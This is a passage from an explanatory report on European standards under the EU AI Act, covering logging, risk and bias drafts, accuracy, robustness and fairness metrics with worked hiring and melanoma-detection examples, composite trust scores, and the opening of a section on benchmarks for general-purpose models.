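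Suppose the hiring company has to decide whether wrongly rejecting an applicant does irreversible harm. It might argue that the harm is reversible because the applicant can apply elsewhere, and delete its logs after six months. The applicant might reply that this job is permanently lost. If so, the company would have to keep its logs until somebody could discover the wrongful rejection, which might take years. The draft's definition of harm favours the applicant in one respect, because it includes interference with a fundamental right even if the person is unaware of it. But the company decides whether the harm is irreversible, and that decision determines whether the logs still exist when an investigator asks for them.

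Keeping logs of job applications for years also puts applicants' privacy at risk. The logs contain personal data, which EU law does not allow companies to keep for longer than necessary. A company could remove names and other identifying details, but then it might no longer be able to tell which applicants the software had treated unfairly.

The law gives companies much less choice about what to log for remote biometric identification, such as comparing the faces of people in a crowd with a police watchlist. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises Article 12 as requiring logs to show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. The logging draft adds detailed requirements on each of these points. An auditor can check these requirements one by one, whereas with the ranking software the auditor must first judge whether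 the company chose the right events to log.

The draft also leaves the form of the logs fairly open. It builds on ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard in preparation that covers details such as error codes, failed operations, recovery steps and time stamps. VDE, which sells consulting on the subject, notes that it imposes no fixed format. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards could go further and define a log's fields, including inputs, outputs, the system's confidence, the model version and any outside tools it used. An open format suits very different products, but it makes them hard to compare. If one vendor logs every applicant's score and another logs only the final verdict, an authority can check how close the decisions were only for the first vendor's system.

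### What logs can and cannot prove

Under the logging draft, traceability is meant to let an authority or the provider reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system was operating like "the version placed on the market" and within its intended purpose.

Logs can be valuable evidence. If the company installs an update on a Monday and the share of applicants its software shortlists falls from 16% to 9%, an investigator with good logs could date the fall, connect it to the update and see whether recruiters began to overrule the software more often. The company could not plausibly claim that nothing had changed, and an applicant who complained that week would have some evidence to rely on.

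But the logs do not show whether 9% is better than 16%. The software may have become stricter for good reasons, or it may have started to reject suitable people. Somebody has to read and judge a sample of the applications to find out. The logs also cannot show that older people were affected more than younger ones unless they record applicants' ages or an investigator can get the ages elsewhere. And if the version on the market already favoured graduates of a few universities, perfect logs would confirm that the software still favoured them as it did when it was sold.

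Logs are also more useful for explaining suspected failures than for finding unexpected ones, because the company chooses which events to log based on its own risk analysis. If it never considered that its software might treat older applicants unfairly, it may not log anything that would help to detect this. The duty to reassess which events are logged is meant for such cases, but someone has to notice the problem first, perhaps through a complaint.

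Logs become more useful when combined with tests of the people who use the system. Logs could show that recruiters overrule 3% of the software's decisions, and a test with planted errors could show whether they overrule the right ones. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the human oversight draft, contains a subclause called "Testing for automation bias", which is the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough scrutiny. If the final standard makes the test compulsory, providers will have to measure this tendency, which the legislation itself does not require.

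The same draft distinguishes oversight after the fact, oversight in response to alerts, and continuous monitoring. It also has subclauses on how quickly people need to react, what to do when real-time intervention is technically impossible, and functions for disregarding, overriding or reversing an output. A tester can measure the time available to react. A recruiter usually has days to correct a ranking, but the operator of a machine may have only a second, and a human overseer is not much of a safeguard in that case.

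### Five other standards

The rest of the programme contains more processes than metrics, and more metrics than thresholds:

| Standard | Subject | What it fixes | Cited in the Official Journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | A process; the provider sets the limits for its tests | Yes, on 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | A process; the provider sets the criteria for acceptable risk | No |
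| prEN 18283 | Bias | A process and measures of bias; no threshold in its stated scope | No |
| prEN 18284 | Datasets | A process and metrics of data quality; no threshold in its stated scope | No |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | A process and tests, with "objective criteria" for judging measures | No |

The Commission can cite only finished standards, so EN 18286 on quality management is the only one of these with legal effect. CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft required providers to write test plans with "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results. The hiring company would have to state its pass mark but could choose what it was. It would also have to define what counts as a breach of its quality objectives, including any margin by which a result could miss the threshold and still be accepted. If its pass mark were 90%, for example, its own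 procedures could allow it to accept 88%.

One example in the same draft says it is "essential" to consult workers and their representatives when developing a system to manage or recruit workers. However, the clause that this example illustrates only recommends that the provider "should consider" consultation. JTC 21 revised the draft before publication, so the wording of the final standard may differ.

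CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft of prEN 18228, is the most explicit about thresholds. It requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". The provider sets criteria for each remaining risk and for all of them together, following a policy for which its management is responsible. One annex covers criteria for interference with fundamental rights, and another covers the objective evidence behind the criteria. The hiring company could learn from evidence how often its software misjudges older applicants and how this harms them, but not how many such errors are acceptable.

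The draft settles the earlier dispute over the meaning of risk by using the Act's definition, and it states that it is not intended for managing risks to the organisation itself. According to ELOT's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the Greek enquiry ran from 7 May to 30 June 2026. DIN has marked its edition of the draft as withdrawn and given no reason, but Portail Qualité still listed the standard as under development in July.

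The standards on bias and datasets will probably contain the most metrics. ETUC says prEN 18284 defines metrics for the representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness of datasets. The bias standard, prEN 18283, is broader than the data requirements in Article 10 because it covers bias from an algorithm's design as well as from data. But it covers only bias that the provider or deployer did not intend. If an employer asks for software that prefers graduates of certain universities, the preference is arguably intended and outside the standard, even if it excludes most applicants from poorer families. JTC 21 planned to send both drafts to the Commission by 15 June 2026, and both were still under development in July.

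CEN-CENELEC's cybersecurity draft comes closest to setting a threshold. It covers attacks such as data poisoning (corrupting the training data) and adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail). For each kind of attack, it deals separately with prevention, detection, response, repair and control. It is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate, and has a subclause on acceptance criteria for tests. But where a technique is not "reasonably attainable", the provider can use another if it justifies this in the technical documentation. This exception is sensible because defences change quickly, but it means that an assessor will sometimes have to judge an argument instead of a test result.

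The cybersecurity draft also shows how easily the older idea of risk can return. It includes the Act's definition of risk, but one of its notes on cybersecurity risk refers to harm "to an organization". The draft avoids setting up a separate risk process and leaves such risks to the general one, the same process that should protect the applicants.

### The argument over thresholds

Bisconti and Galisai defend this approach. StandICT.eu lists Bisconti, as chair, among the people involved in the logging standard. The two argue that AI is rarely a product on its own. For example, a program that predicts when equipment will fail does little harm by itself. The danger depends on how operators interpret its warnings, how false alarms affect their trust and how maintenance schedules change. A committee that writes for all sectors cannot know these things, so it cannot choose a sensible limit.

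They would therefore have the general standards define families of tests and let sector profiles set their own limits. A profile for clinical software could demand a minimum sensitivity, the share of ill patients the software detects, and a minimum specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. It could also require the software's confidence to be equally reliable for different groups of patients. A profile for railways could use the same tests with different limits, so laboratories would need only one set of tools and skills.

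Bisconti and Galisai suggest releasing a system in stages when nobody yet knows the right limit, with monitoring to catch early signs of harm. They claim that common procedures let people compare systems, notice when one gets worse and hold providers to their promises, though they do not claim that this solves AI safety.

The objection is that the provider sets the limit that decides whether its own product passes. Suppose two companies sell ranking software that misjudges 21% of older applicants. The first has set its maximum error rate at 25% and the second at 15%. Both have followed the same procedure, documented their reasons and tested their software properly. The first company passes and the second fails, although their products are equally accurate for these applicants. An auditor who checks only the procedure would reward the company with the looser limit, and other companies would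 soon loosen theirs.

Defenders could reply that an authority may still find a limit of 25% too lenient, and that a general limit for every kind of AI would be worse. This is a good argument against putting thresholds into horizontal standards, but it doesn't justify leaving them out of all standards. The proposal also depends on profiles that mostly do not exist. ETUC reports international work on AI in healthcare and finance, and Portail Qualité lists a European draft on evaluating computer vision, which is a technology rather than a use. None of these would give the hiring company a limit.

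Sector profiles can also make it unclear who is responsible for checking a control. Bisconti and Galisai warn that the authority for a sector and the authority for digital technology may each assume that the other is doing it. This could easily happen with recruitment, which involves labour law, data protection and the AI Act. Until a profile exists, requiring providers to publish their limits next to their results would be a modest improvement. Buyers could then see that one company had allowed errors for 25% of older applicants and the other for only 15%, and ask the first company why.

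### Late standards and a faster procedure

JTC 21 did most of this work under growing time pressure. It missed the deadline of 31 August 2025, and the Commission then pressed for the standards, which CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* calls "long-overdue". The technical board of CEN and CENELEC, which oversees all their committees, responded with two decisions.

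On 30 September 2025 the board stopped registering new proposals not directly linked to the Commission's request. The pause lasts until JTC 21 has held its enquiries on the requested standards and dealt with the comments. It frees experts for the overdue work but could delay the sector profiles that the case for general standards depends on. Whether a recruitment profile would count as directly linked to the request is debatable, since the Commission asked for specific levels only "where justified".

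In mid-October the board let drafts skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry. It also asked the committee to form small groups of experts who were already active to finish the six most delayed drafts. The small groups would then send the drafts to the full working groups for information and final comments.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the shortcut exceptional and temporary, and stresses that the enquiry remains open to everyone. ETUC reports that some experts in the working groups were concerned about the decisions, but doesn't give their reasons. The chair of JTC 21 wrote an implementation plan to take the concerns into account.

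When JTC 21 uses the shortcut, it leaves comments from the enquiry for the next version of the standard. A consumer group could point out a serious gap, and the Commission could still cite the uncorrected text, which might then have legal effect for years. The small drafting groups also favour people who can already attend often, in a committee where civil society has trouble keeping up. Still, a standard with known faults may be better than none, provided that a corrected version follows soon.

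The draft standard on quality management was the first to test the new rules, but it could not use them. The working group agreed on the draft unanimously on 14 October 2025. When the national members voted in the enquiry, it fell short on both the number of members in favour and the share weighted by population. Members and others sent in 1,288 comments, according to ETUC, and the experts scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March 2026 to discuss the disputed ones. The revised text then went to the formal vote that closed in June.

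The enquiry showed that experts who agree unanimously in a JTC 21 working group may not represent the countries that appoint them. If the draft had passed, the committee could have published it immediately and kept all 1,288 comments for a second version. The failed vote delayed the standard by several months, but those who objected got a hearing before it acquired legal effect.

### New dates and a proposed reform

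The delays led the EU to change the law. Under the original Act, the requirements for high-risk systems would have applied from 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and a year later for regulated products. No standard had been cited by then, so companies would have had to comply without a presumption of conformity. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the requirements start only after it had confirmed that standards or other support were available, with final dates in case this took too long. The Digital Omnibus of 2026 instead fixed the start dates at December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products.

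Fixed dates give companies more certainty, but the standards may still not be ready in time. The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's logging draft gives a publication date of 30 May 2027. The Commission cited EN 18286 about four months after the formal vote on that standard closed. If the Commission takes as long to cite the logging standard, the hiring company will have about two months between the citation and its compliance deadline.

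Accuracy is in a worse position. EN 18286 took 349 days from the start of its enquiry to its citation. At that pace, an accuracy standard would have to go to enquiry by 18 December 2026 to have legal effect on 2 December 2027, and in early December DIN still listed no draft. A positive first vote could save several months. If no standard is cited in time, the company will have to show without one that its software is accurate enough.

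Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write common specifications as a fallback. These give providers the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard, and the Commission must repeal them once it cites a standard that covers the same requirements. It can write them if the standards bodies fail to deliver on time, among other reasons, and if no citation is likely within a reasonable period. The first condition is already met for accuracy, and the second may soon be, but in February 2026 the Commission still had no plans to use this power.

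According to Adach, the reform of standardisation law that the Commission proposed in October 2026 also covers common specifications. Until now, individual laws such as the AI Act have set their own conditions for them. Common specifications would have a clear advantage over standards in that the Commission would be politically responsible for their content and its documents come under the EU's rules on public access. They would not make it easier to choose a threshold, because Commission officials know no better than JTC 21 how many suitable applicants a ranking program should be allowed to reject, and they too could leave the number to the provider. Until the European Parliament and the member states agree on the proposal, the 2012 law and the conditions in Article 41 continue to apply.

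## 2025 to 2026: turning accuracy, robustness and fairness into numbers

Until there is a standard or common specification for accuracy, providers have to choose their own metrics and pass marks. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and which score to accept. In making each of these technical choices, providers also decide which errors people should tolerate.

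Their example is software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in photographs of moles. It would probably count as high-risk because it is a medical device. Its results are easier to check than those of hiring software because a laboratory can examine a removed mole.

### Which errors count

The figures in this table are hypothetical. The first two columns of results cover 100,000 people, of whom 200 have melanoma. One system clears everybody, while System A flags 90% of the people with melanoma and clears 95% of the others. The last column shows System A's results when 20% of patients have melanoma, as might happen in a specialist clinic.

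| Measure | Definition | Clears everybody | System A | System A in the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that are right | 99.8% | 94.99% | 94% |
| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of melanomas flagged | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | Share of healthy people cleared | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Precision | Share of alarms that are right | No alarms | 3.5% | 82% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of all-clears that are right | 99.8% | 99.98% | 97.4% |

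The system that clears everybody has higher accuracy than System A but finds no melanomas. System A finds 180 of the 200 melanomas, but it also raises alarms for 4,990 healthy people, so only about 3.5% of its alarms are correct.

Accuracy produces this odd ranking because it treats a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad, even though a false alarm means worry and an unnecessary appointment, while a missed melanoma can kill. Precision ignores missed melanomas and sensitivity ignores false alarms, so neither is enough by itself. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues consider multiplying one kind of error by a factor for its relative harm, but they note that weighing a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service is ethically controversial.

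It is also hard to avoid. A more cautious System B might flag 98% of melanomas but clear only 85% of healthy people. Among the 100,000 people, it would find 16 more melanomas than System A and raise 9,980 more false alarms. System B is the better choice only if missing one melanoma is worse than raising about 624 false alarms. A hospital that buys either system is making a judgement about this, even if nobody there has calculated the figure.

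Developers often try to correct for rare diseases with balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. A system that clears everybody then scores only 50%. But balanced accuracy also sets how many false alarms are equivalent to one missed case, and that number depends on how common the disease is. Among the 100,000 people, one missed melanoma is equivalent to 499 false alarms, because there are 499 healthy people for every patient. In the clinic it is equivalent to four, although nobody decided that a missed melanoma matters less there.

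### Balancing several measures

A developer who cares about both precision and sensitivity can report them separately or combine them. The usual combination is the F-score:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × sensitivity / (β² × precision + sensitivity)

With β set to 1, both count equally, and System A scores 0.07 among the general population and 0.86 in the clinic. A higher β favours sensitivity, but it is hard to see by how much. With β set to 2, the formula gives each missed melanoma four times the weight of a false alarm, but the effect on the final score also depends on how many melanomas the system finds. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that even a developer who knows the right balance will struggle to express it through β, and that an auditor will find it even harder to infer the developer's judgement from the score.

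They prefer separate figures, which tell a doctor more about the likely errors. The AI Act only partly supports this, because Annex IV explicitly requires separate figures for specific groups of people but not for different metrics. Someone must also still decide how to weigh the separate figures against each other. A company that demands 95% sensitivity but accepts 20% precision, for example, has treated missed cases as worse than false alarms.

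### The data behind the score

System A's precision rose from 3.5% to 82% in the table only because the patients were different. A company could therefore correctly measure 82% precision for an app in a specialist clinic, then sell it to the public, for whom nearly all its alarms would be false.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues begin with an app that, according to press reports, detects skin cancer with "99.8% accuracy". The number probably comes from Edge Health's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection*, a white paper that England's National Health Service commissioned on DERM, a system that assesses skin lesions. In the white paper, 99.8% is the negative predictive value for melanoma, which is the share of lesions DERM classified as not melanoma that were in fact not melanoma. Clinical Trials Arena reports 98.9% on the same measure for dermatologists who see patients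 in person. The white paper draws on 33,693 lesions, 835 of them melanomas. Classifying them all as not melanoma would have given a negative predictive value of about 97.5%, so DERM improves on that baseline, but by less than "99.8% accuracy" suggests.

A hospital department in North West England later obtained a very different number. Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, compared DERM's verdicts with laboratory results for 353 lesions:

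| Measure | DERM | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95.3% | 88.5% |
| Specificity | 21% | 61% |
| Precision | 46.5% | 62.1% |
| Negative predictive value | 85% | 88% |

Edge Health counted only melanomas, while the hospital counted every skin cancer, so the drop from 99.8% to 85% does not mean that DERM had become worse. The hospital also used only lesions that doctors had found suspicious enough to remove or sample, and the published figures imply that about 42% of these were cancers. DERM is also more likely to flag a harmless mole if it is one that worries a dermatologist, which helps to explain the low specificity. Both sensitivities may be too high, because the comparison leaves out any cancer that nobody sampled.

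The test data also determine which people the score applies to. Developers commonly use stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of, say, men and women the same in the test set as in the full dataset. This becomes difficult with several characteristics at once. A test set can contain the right share of women and the right share of people with dark skin but hardly any women with dark skin. The score is also a less reliable guide to how the system will perform on new patients if some photographs of a patient are in the training data and others are in the test data.

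Of the 1,230 lesions that went through the hospital's AI pathway, 16 belonged to Asian patients and four to African patients. Four cases are too few to give a reliable error rate. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), guidance from the public body that assesses treatments for the English health service, found that most of the evidence on DERM came from people with white skin. It therefore requires a health professional to review the results of people with black or brown skin. This is a sensible response to missing data, because DERM can still assess these patients but cannot discharge them without a human check.

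### How good is good enough

The most natural threshold is that software should be at least as good as a doctor, but how high that is depends on the doctor. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, a meta-analysis from March 2026, covers nine studies of dermatologists, whose sensitivity for melanoma ranged from 41.8% to 96.6%, with a pooled estimate of 78.6%. System A's 90% is above the pooled estimate but below the top of the range.

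Developers and authorities have set higher targets for sensitivity and accepted many false alarms. DERM's researchers set a minimum sensitivity of 95% for melanoma before measuring it, according to their 2024 *Response* to a critique. *Learnings from the first AI-enabled skin cancer device for primary care* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised DermaSensor, a device for doctors who are not dermatologists, on evidence that included a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 20.7%. The device therefore flagged about four in five harmless lesions. System A would fail a 95% sensitivity target, although it raises far fewer false alarms than DermaSensor.

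Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues tie the threshold to the system's role. If software replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients, they would expect it to outperform dermatologists. If it only supports a family doctor who would otherwise decide alone, a lower level of performance may be enough. The same program can therefore be accurate enough for one role but not another, so a declared threshold is incomplete unless the provider also states the role.

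The hospital's 95.3% sensitivity has a 95% confidence interval from 90.5% to 98.1%. A regulator who looked only at the central figure would pass the system against a 95% target, while one who wanted the whole interval above the target would fail it or ask for a test on more patients. Either rule is defensible, but the provider should have to state which one it is using before the test.

### Robust to what

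Article 15 also requires robustness, but even what that property means is unclear. According to *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), a technical report on neural networks that Europe adopted from ISO and IEC describes it as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". No system can do that, so Tamponi and colleagues instead ask which aspect of performance should stay stable, which disturbances it should withstand, and how large a loss is tolerable.

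They compare two seemingly similar studies that trained neural networks to recognise disease in medical images, one for kidney cancer in tissue samples and the other for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. The kidney cancer researchers feared manipulation, so they used six kinds of attack, each at three strengths, that slightly altered images to mislead the system. The tuberculosis researchers were concerned about unfamiliar patients, so they trained their system on X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones.

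Both groups measured AUROC before and after the disturbance. AUROC is the chance that the system gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy one. But the groups tested different kinds of robustness. A system that resists manipulated images may still work poorly in another country, and vice versa. A hospital would therefore learn almost nothing from a manual that lists "robustness: 0.93" without naming the disturbance.

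Whether a loss of performance is tolerable depends partly on how developers calculate it. One common formula divides performance under disturbance by normal performance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses this ratio, capped at 1, for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The ratio is meaningful only alongside the system's normal performance. If blurred photographs reduce a melanoma system's sensitivity from 90% to 81%, its ratio is 0.90. A weaker system that falls from 60% to 57% gets 0.95 and looks more robust, though it misses many more cancers. The system that clears everybody keeps its 99.8% accuracy however blurred the photographs are, so its ratio is 1.

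Tamponi and colleagues argue that the disturbances that matter depend on the use, the data and the type of model. Deliberate attacks matter a great deal for self-driving cars, for example, but not necessarily for an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus. Like Bisconti and Galisai, they conclude that horizontal standards are not enough. The Commission's research centre has asked for a few general requirements that are also "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" to guide particular uses, but Tamponi and colleagues consider this hardly feasible.

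Tamponi and colleagues would likewise add more specific standards for each domain, listing the likely disturbances and suitable tests. For melanoma software, the list might include poor lighting, unfamiliar cameras and hair across the mole, and a provider who left one out would have to say why. Because standards age quickly, the standards bodies would also maintain a repository of good practice to which providers could add methods and experiences. The repository is more questionable, because the companies with the most staff would probably contribute the most tests, and they have little reason to propose one that their own product fails. The proposal limits this danger by treating contributions as informative only, but providers can then ignore the inconvenient ones.

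### Three meanings of fair

Fairness has plenty of metrics, but they can contradict one another. The hiring company shows this with a new set of invented numbers. Of 100 men who apply, 50 are suitable. Of 100 women, 30 are. These shares are the groups' base rates. Write S for "shortlisted", Q for "suitable" and P for the probability, with the condition after the vertical bar. Three common definitions of fairness are then:

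- Demographic parity, which requires equal shortlisting rates: P(S | man) = P(S | woman).
- Equalised odds, which requires equal rates among suitable and among unsuitable people: P(S | Q, man) = P(S | Q, woman), and P(S | not Q, man) = P(S | not Q, woman).
- Predictive parity, which requires a place on the shortlist to mean the same for both groups: P(Q | S, man) = P(Q | S, woman).

The software shortlists 40 suitable and 10 unsuitable men, and 24 suitable and 14 unsuitable women.

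| What the company compares | Men | Women | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted, of all applicants | 50/100 = 50% | 38/100 = 38% | No |
| Shortlisted, of suitable applicants | 40/50 = 80% | 24/30 = 80% | Yes |
| Shortlisted, of unsuitable applicants | 10/50 = 20% | 14/70 = 20% | Yes |
| Suitable, of those shortlisted | 40/50 = 80% | 24/38 = 63% | No |

The software satisfies equalised odds but violates the other two definitions. The company could achieve demographic parity by shortlisting 12 more women, but only six suitable women remain, so at least six of the 12 would be unsuitable. The software would then shortlist at least 20 of the 70 unsuitable women (29%), compared with 20% of the unsuitable men, which would violate equalised odds.

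Better programming would not remove the conflict, short of a system that makes no mistakes. If *b* is the base rate, *t* the rate of correct alarms and *f* the rate of false ones, then:

precision = *b* × *t* / (*b* × *t* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

When *t* and *f* are the same for both groups and *b* differs, precision must differ too. The same arithmetic moved System A from 3.5% to 82%. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova described this problem in 2017 for software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. Even a perfect system would shortlist 50 men and 30 women, which violates demographic parity.

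The base rates may be wrong. If "suitable" means that recruiters approved of an applicant in the past, and they overlooked 20 good women, both groups really contain 50 suitable people. The equal rates in the table would only show that the software treats men and women alike by the standards of biased recruiters. No fairness metric that relies on these labels can detect the problem.

European discrimination law does not prescribe any of the three definitions. It prohibits direct discrimination, which means treating somebody worse because of a characteristic such as sex, and indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage. Such a practice is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim and is "appropriate and necessary", in the words of the EU's 2006 directive on equal treatment of men and women at work. The gap between 50% and 38% could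 lead to an indirect discrimination case, and equalised odds would be part of the company's defence. But a court would also weigh the software's purpose and the alternatives to it, as in the case of the height rule for Greek police recruits.

Satisfying a metric can even create a legal problem. The easiest way to reach demographic parity is to lower the cut-off score for women, which means treating applicants differently because of their sex. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a Bremen rule that automatically promoted women over equally qualified men where women were under-represented. Later rulings allowed preferences that leave room for individual circumstances. A company that automatically adjusts cut-offs to reach parity could therefore lose in court.

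The choice of error matters as much as the comparison. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) gives an example of a fairness commitment: no demographic group should have a false positive rate above 7.5%. In a system that accuses people of fraud, this cap would protect innocent people. In hiring, a false positive is an unsuitable person who gets an interview, so the same cap would protect the employer, and the software could meet it while rejecting every suitable woman.

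### Adding everything up

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, proposes a single score for accuracy, robustness and fairness to help decide which of a provider's constant software updates are "substantial modifications" under the AI Act. A substantial modification is a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in the first conformity assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. It turns the system into a new one that needs another assessment.

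Ferrario proposes a "trustworthiness level function" that would combine measures such as accuracy, safety, robustness, fairness and explainability into a few levels, for example high, medium and low. A fall to a lower level would prompt the provider to consider a new assessment, but changes within a level would not. Ferrario argues that monitoring each measure separately would be too sensitive, since a small dip in any of them could raise an alarm. Statistical methods such as decision trees could learn the boundaries between levels from data. Ferrario leaves it to the designer to choose the weights and how to combine the measures.

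The simplest rule is a weighted sum, which a designer could then divide into plateaus. Take a melanoma system with these invented scores, where fairness is the sensitivity on darker skin divided by the sensitivity on white skin:

| Dimension | Weight | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Robustness | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Fairness | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
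| Weighted sum | | 0.855 | 0.859 |

The total goes up slightly, but if sensitivity on white skin rose from 92% to 94%, the drop in fairness means sensitivity on darker skin fell from 78% to 61%. If the high plateau starts at 0.8, the provider would see no reason for a new assessment, even though the update nearly doubled the share of melanomas missed in patients with darker skin. VDE's averages of letter grades had the same weakness, but here the score could also determine whether anyone reassesses the system.

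Ferrario accepts some compensation of this kind, since a temporary decline in one dimension "could be tolerable if others remain high". That fits poorly with the Act, under which the test is whether a change affects compliance with the requirements, and a provider cannot offset one requirement against another. Ferrario also compares the function to the star ratings of the car safety programme Euro NCAP. But Euro NCAP requires a minimum result in each area for each star level, so excellent protection of the driver cannot make up for poor protection of pedestrians. A composite with such minimums would answer most of the objection and still ignore trivial dips.

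Designers of other scores have tried various safeguards. *AgentAudit* (2026) combines ten scores for AI agents and concedes that a weighted average can hide "one severe failure behind nine competent scores". It therefore caps the total at 30 out of 100 if security, faithful use of tools or integrity of execution scores 29.9 or less. A security score of 30 does not trigger the cap, and neither does any result, however low, on the other seven scores. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) rejects a total and presents eight dimensions side by side.

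Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, predictability and robustness into an overall score but exclude safety, because they worry about an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. Ferrario cites their work as an example of a composite and names safety among its dimensions, although the overall score leaves it out. Their separate safety score can also hide a rare catastrophe, because it too relies on an average. It multiplies the probability of a violation by the average severity of violations and subtracts the result from 1. An agent with a 1% rate of violations of the highest severity therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent with a 4% rate of the mildest violations, which have a severity of 0.25.

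A composite score also needs a margin of error, which is easy to miscalculate. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, 2026) studies a score that averages accuracy, explainability and robustness with equal weights. All three are measured on the same test data, so an unlucky sample can distort them together. In simulations, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time contained it between 80.2% and 99.8% of the time when calculated as if the three errors were independent. Intervals that accounted for the connection between the errors contained it between 94.1% and 97.1% of the time.

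Treating the three measures as independent can change whether a system passes. On a well-known set of German credit data, their average correlation was about 0.35 for one model. If each contributed equally to the uncertainty, the correct interval would be about 30% wider than one that assumes independence. A score of 0.83 with a margin of 0.025 would clear a threshold of 0.80, but with a margin of 0.033 it might not. Better statistics cannot fix weaknesses in the measures themselves. The "explainability" part of the score measures how much predictions change when researchers remove some of the input data, so a system can do well on it without giving a loan applicant an understandable explanation.

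### Making the judgement visible

Ferrario defends this approach by arguing that the choices should be "explicitly declared and justified" in a standard format. No metric or weight is neutral, but an authority that can see them can dispute them. With the weights in the table above, an inspector could find the fall in fairness within minutes, or recalculate the total with fairness at 0.6 and see it drop from 0.85 to 0.77. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues likewise want providers to document the value judgements behind their metrics as well as the statistical weights. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), which concerns large general-purpose models, goes further and lets readers set one of the weights.

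This is a much better argument than the claim that the numbers are objective. An open judgement that a missed melanoma is as bad as 600 false alarms is better than a hidden judgement that it is as bad as one, even for somebody who thinks the right number is 1,000. But a well-written justification can still be wrong, and disclosing it helps only if someone has the skill and power to object. The people who bear the errors rarely read technical files.

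So far there is little evidence either way. In *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare*, Brodersen, Caggiano and colleagues (2025) promote a method for assessing trustworthy AI but acknowledge that there are few data on how such assessments affect a system's long-term performance or public trust in clinical use. They also warn that compliance could become "box ticking". The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so no authority has yet accepted or rejected a justification under them.

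Researchers could test whether declared choices make systems easier to audit before the law applies. They could give two groups of auditors the same systems, some with a planted flaw such as poor sensitivity on dark skin. One group would see only the composite scores, and the other would also see the weights, the results for each group of patients and the provider's reasons. The declared choices would have helped if the second group found more of the flaws and its members agreed more often. Once the law applies, it will matter how often authorities make providers change a metric or a threshold, and whether systems with better declared scores cause fewer errors in use.

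DERM is an early case in which researchers declared their sensitivity targets in advance and hospital doctors later compared the system's assessments with laboratory results. The doctors found four cancers among patients whom DERM would have discharged without human review. NICE allowed the health service to use DERM for three years from May 2025, on condition that the company collects more evidence, especially on black and brown skin. NICE will then decide whether to recommend routine use.

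## 2024 to 2026: benchmarks as compliance evidence for general-purpose models

DERM has a single purpose, so researchers could set a target for it and doctors could compare its assessments with laboratory results. A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, has many uses, and its developer can't foresee most of them. Article 15 ties the right level of accuracy to a system's intended purpose, which is little help with a model that has no particular purpose. The AI Act therefore regulates these models separately, through duties that began to apply in August 2025.

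Suppose the hiring company builds its next ranking software on another firm's language model. The company is still the provider of the high-risk system. The firm that developed the model has to document it, including the results of its evaluation, and tell companies that build on it what the model can and can't do. If the model is one of the most capable, Article 55 of the Act also requires the developer to evaluate it with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes attacking it to find its weaknesses. Under the same article, the developer must assess and reduce "systemic risks" (risks that could affect the whole EU), report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

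Benchmark scores are the easiest evidence to obtain for such an evaluation. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, and developers routinely publish scores with each new model. But they mostly chose these benchmarks to show how capable their models were, before anyone had to convince a regulator that a model was safe.

### The compute threshold

Legislators first had to decide which models count as the most capable. Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train it. A floating-point operation is one simple calculation, such as a multiplication. Developers can estimate the total for a language model in advance:

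training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

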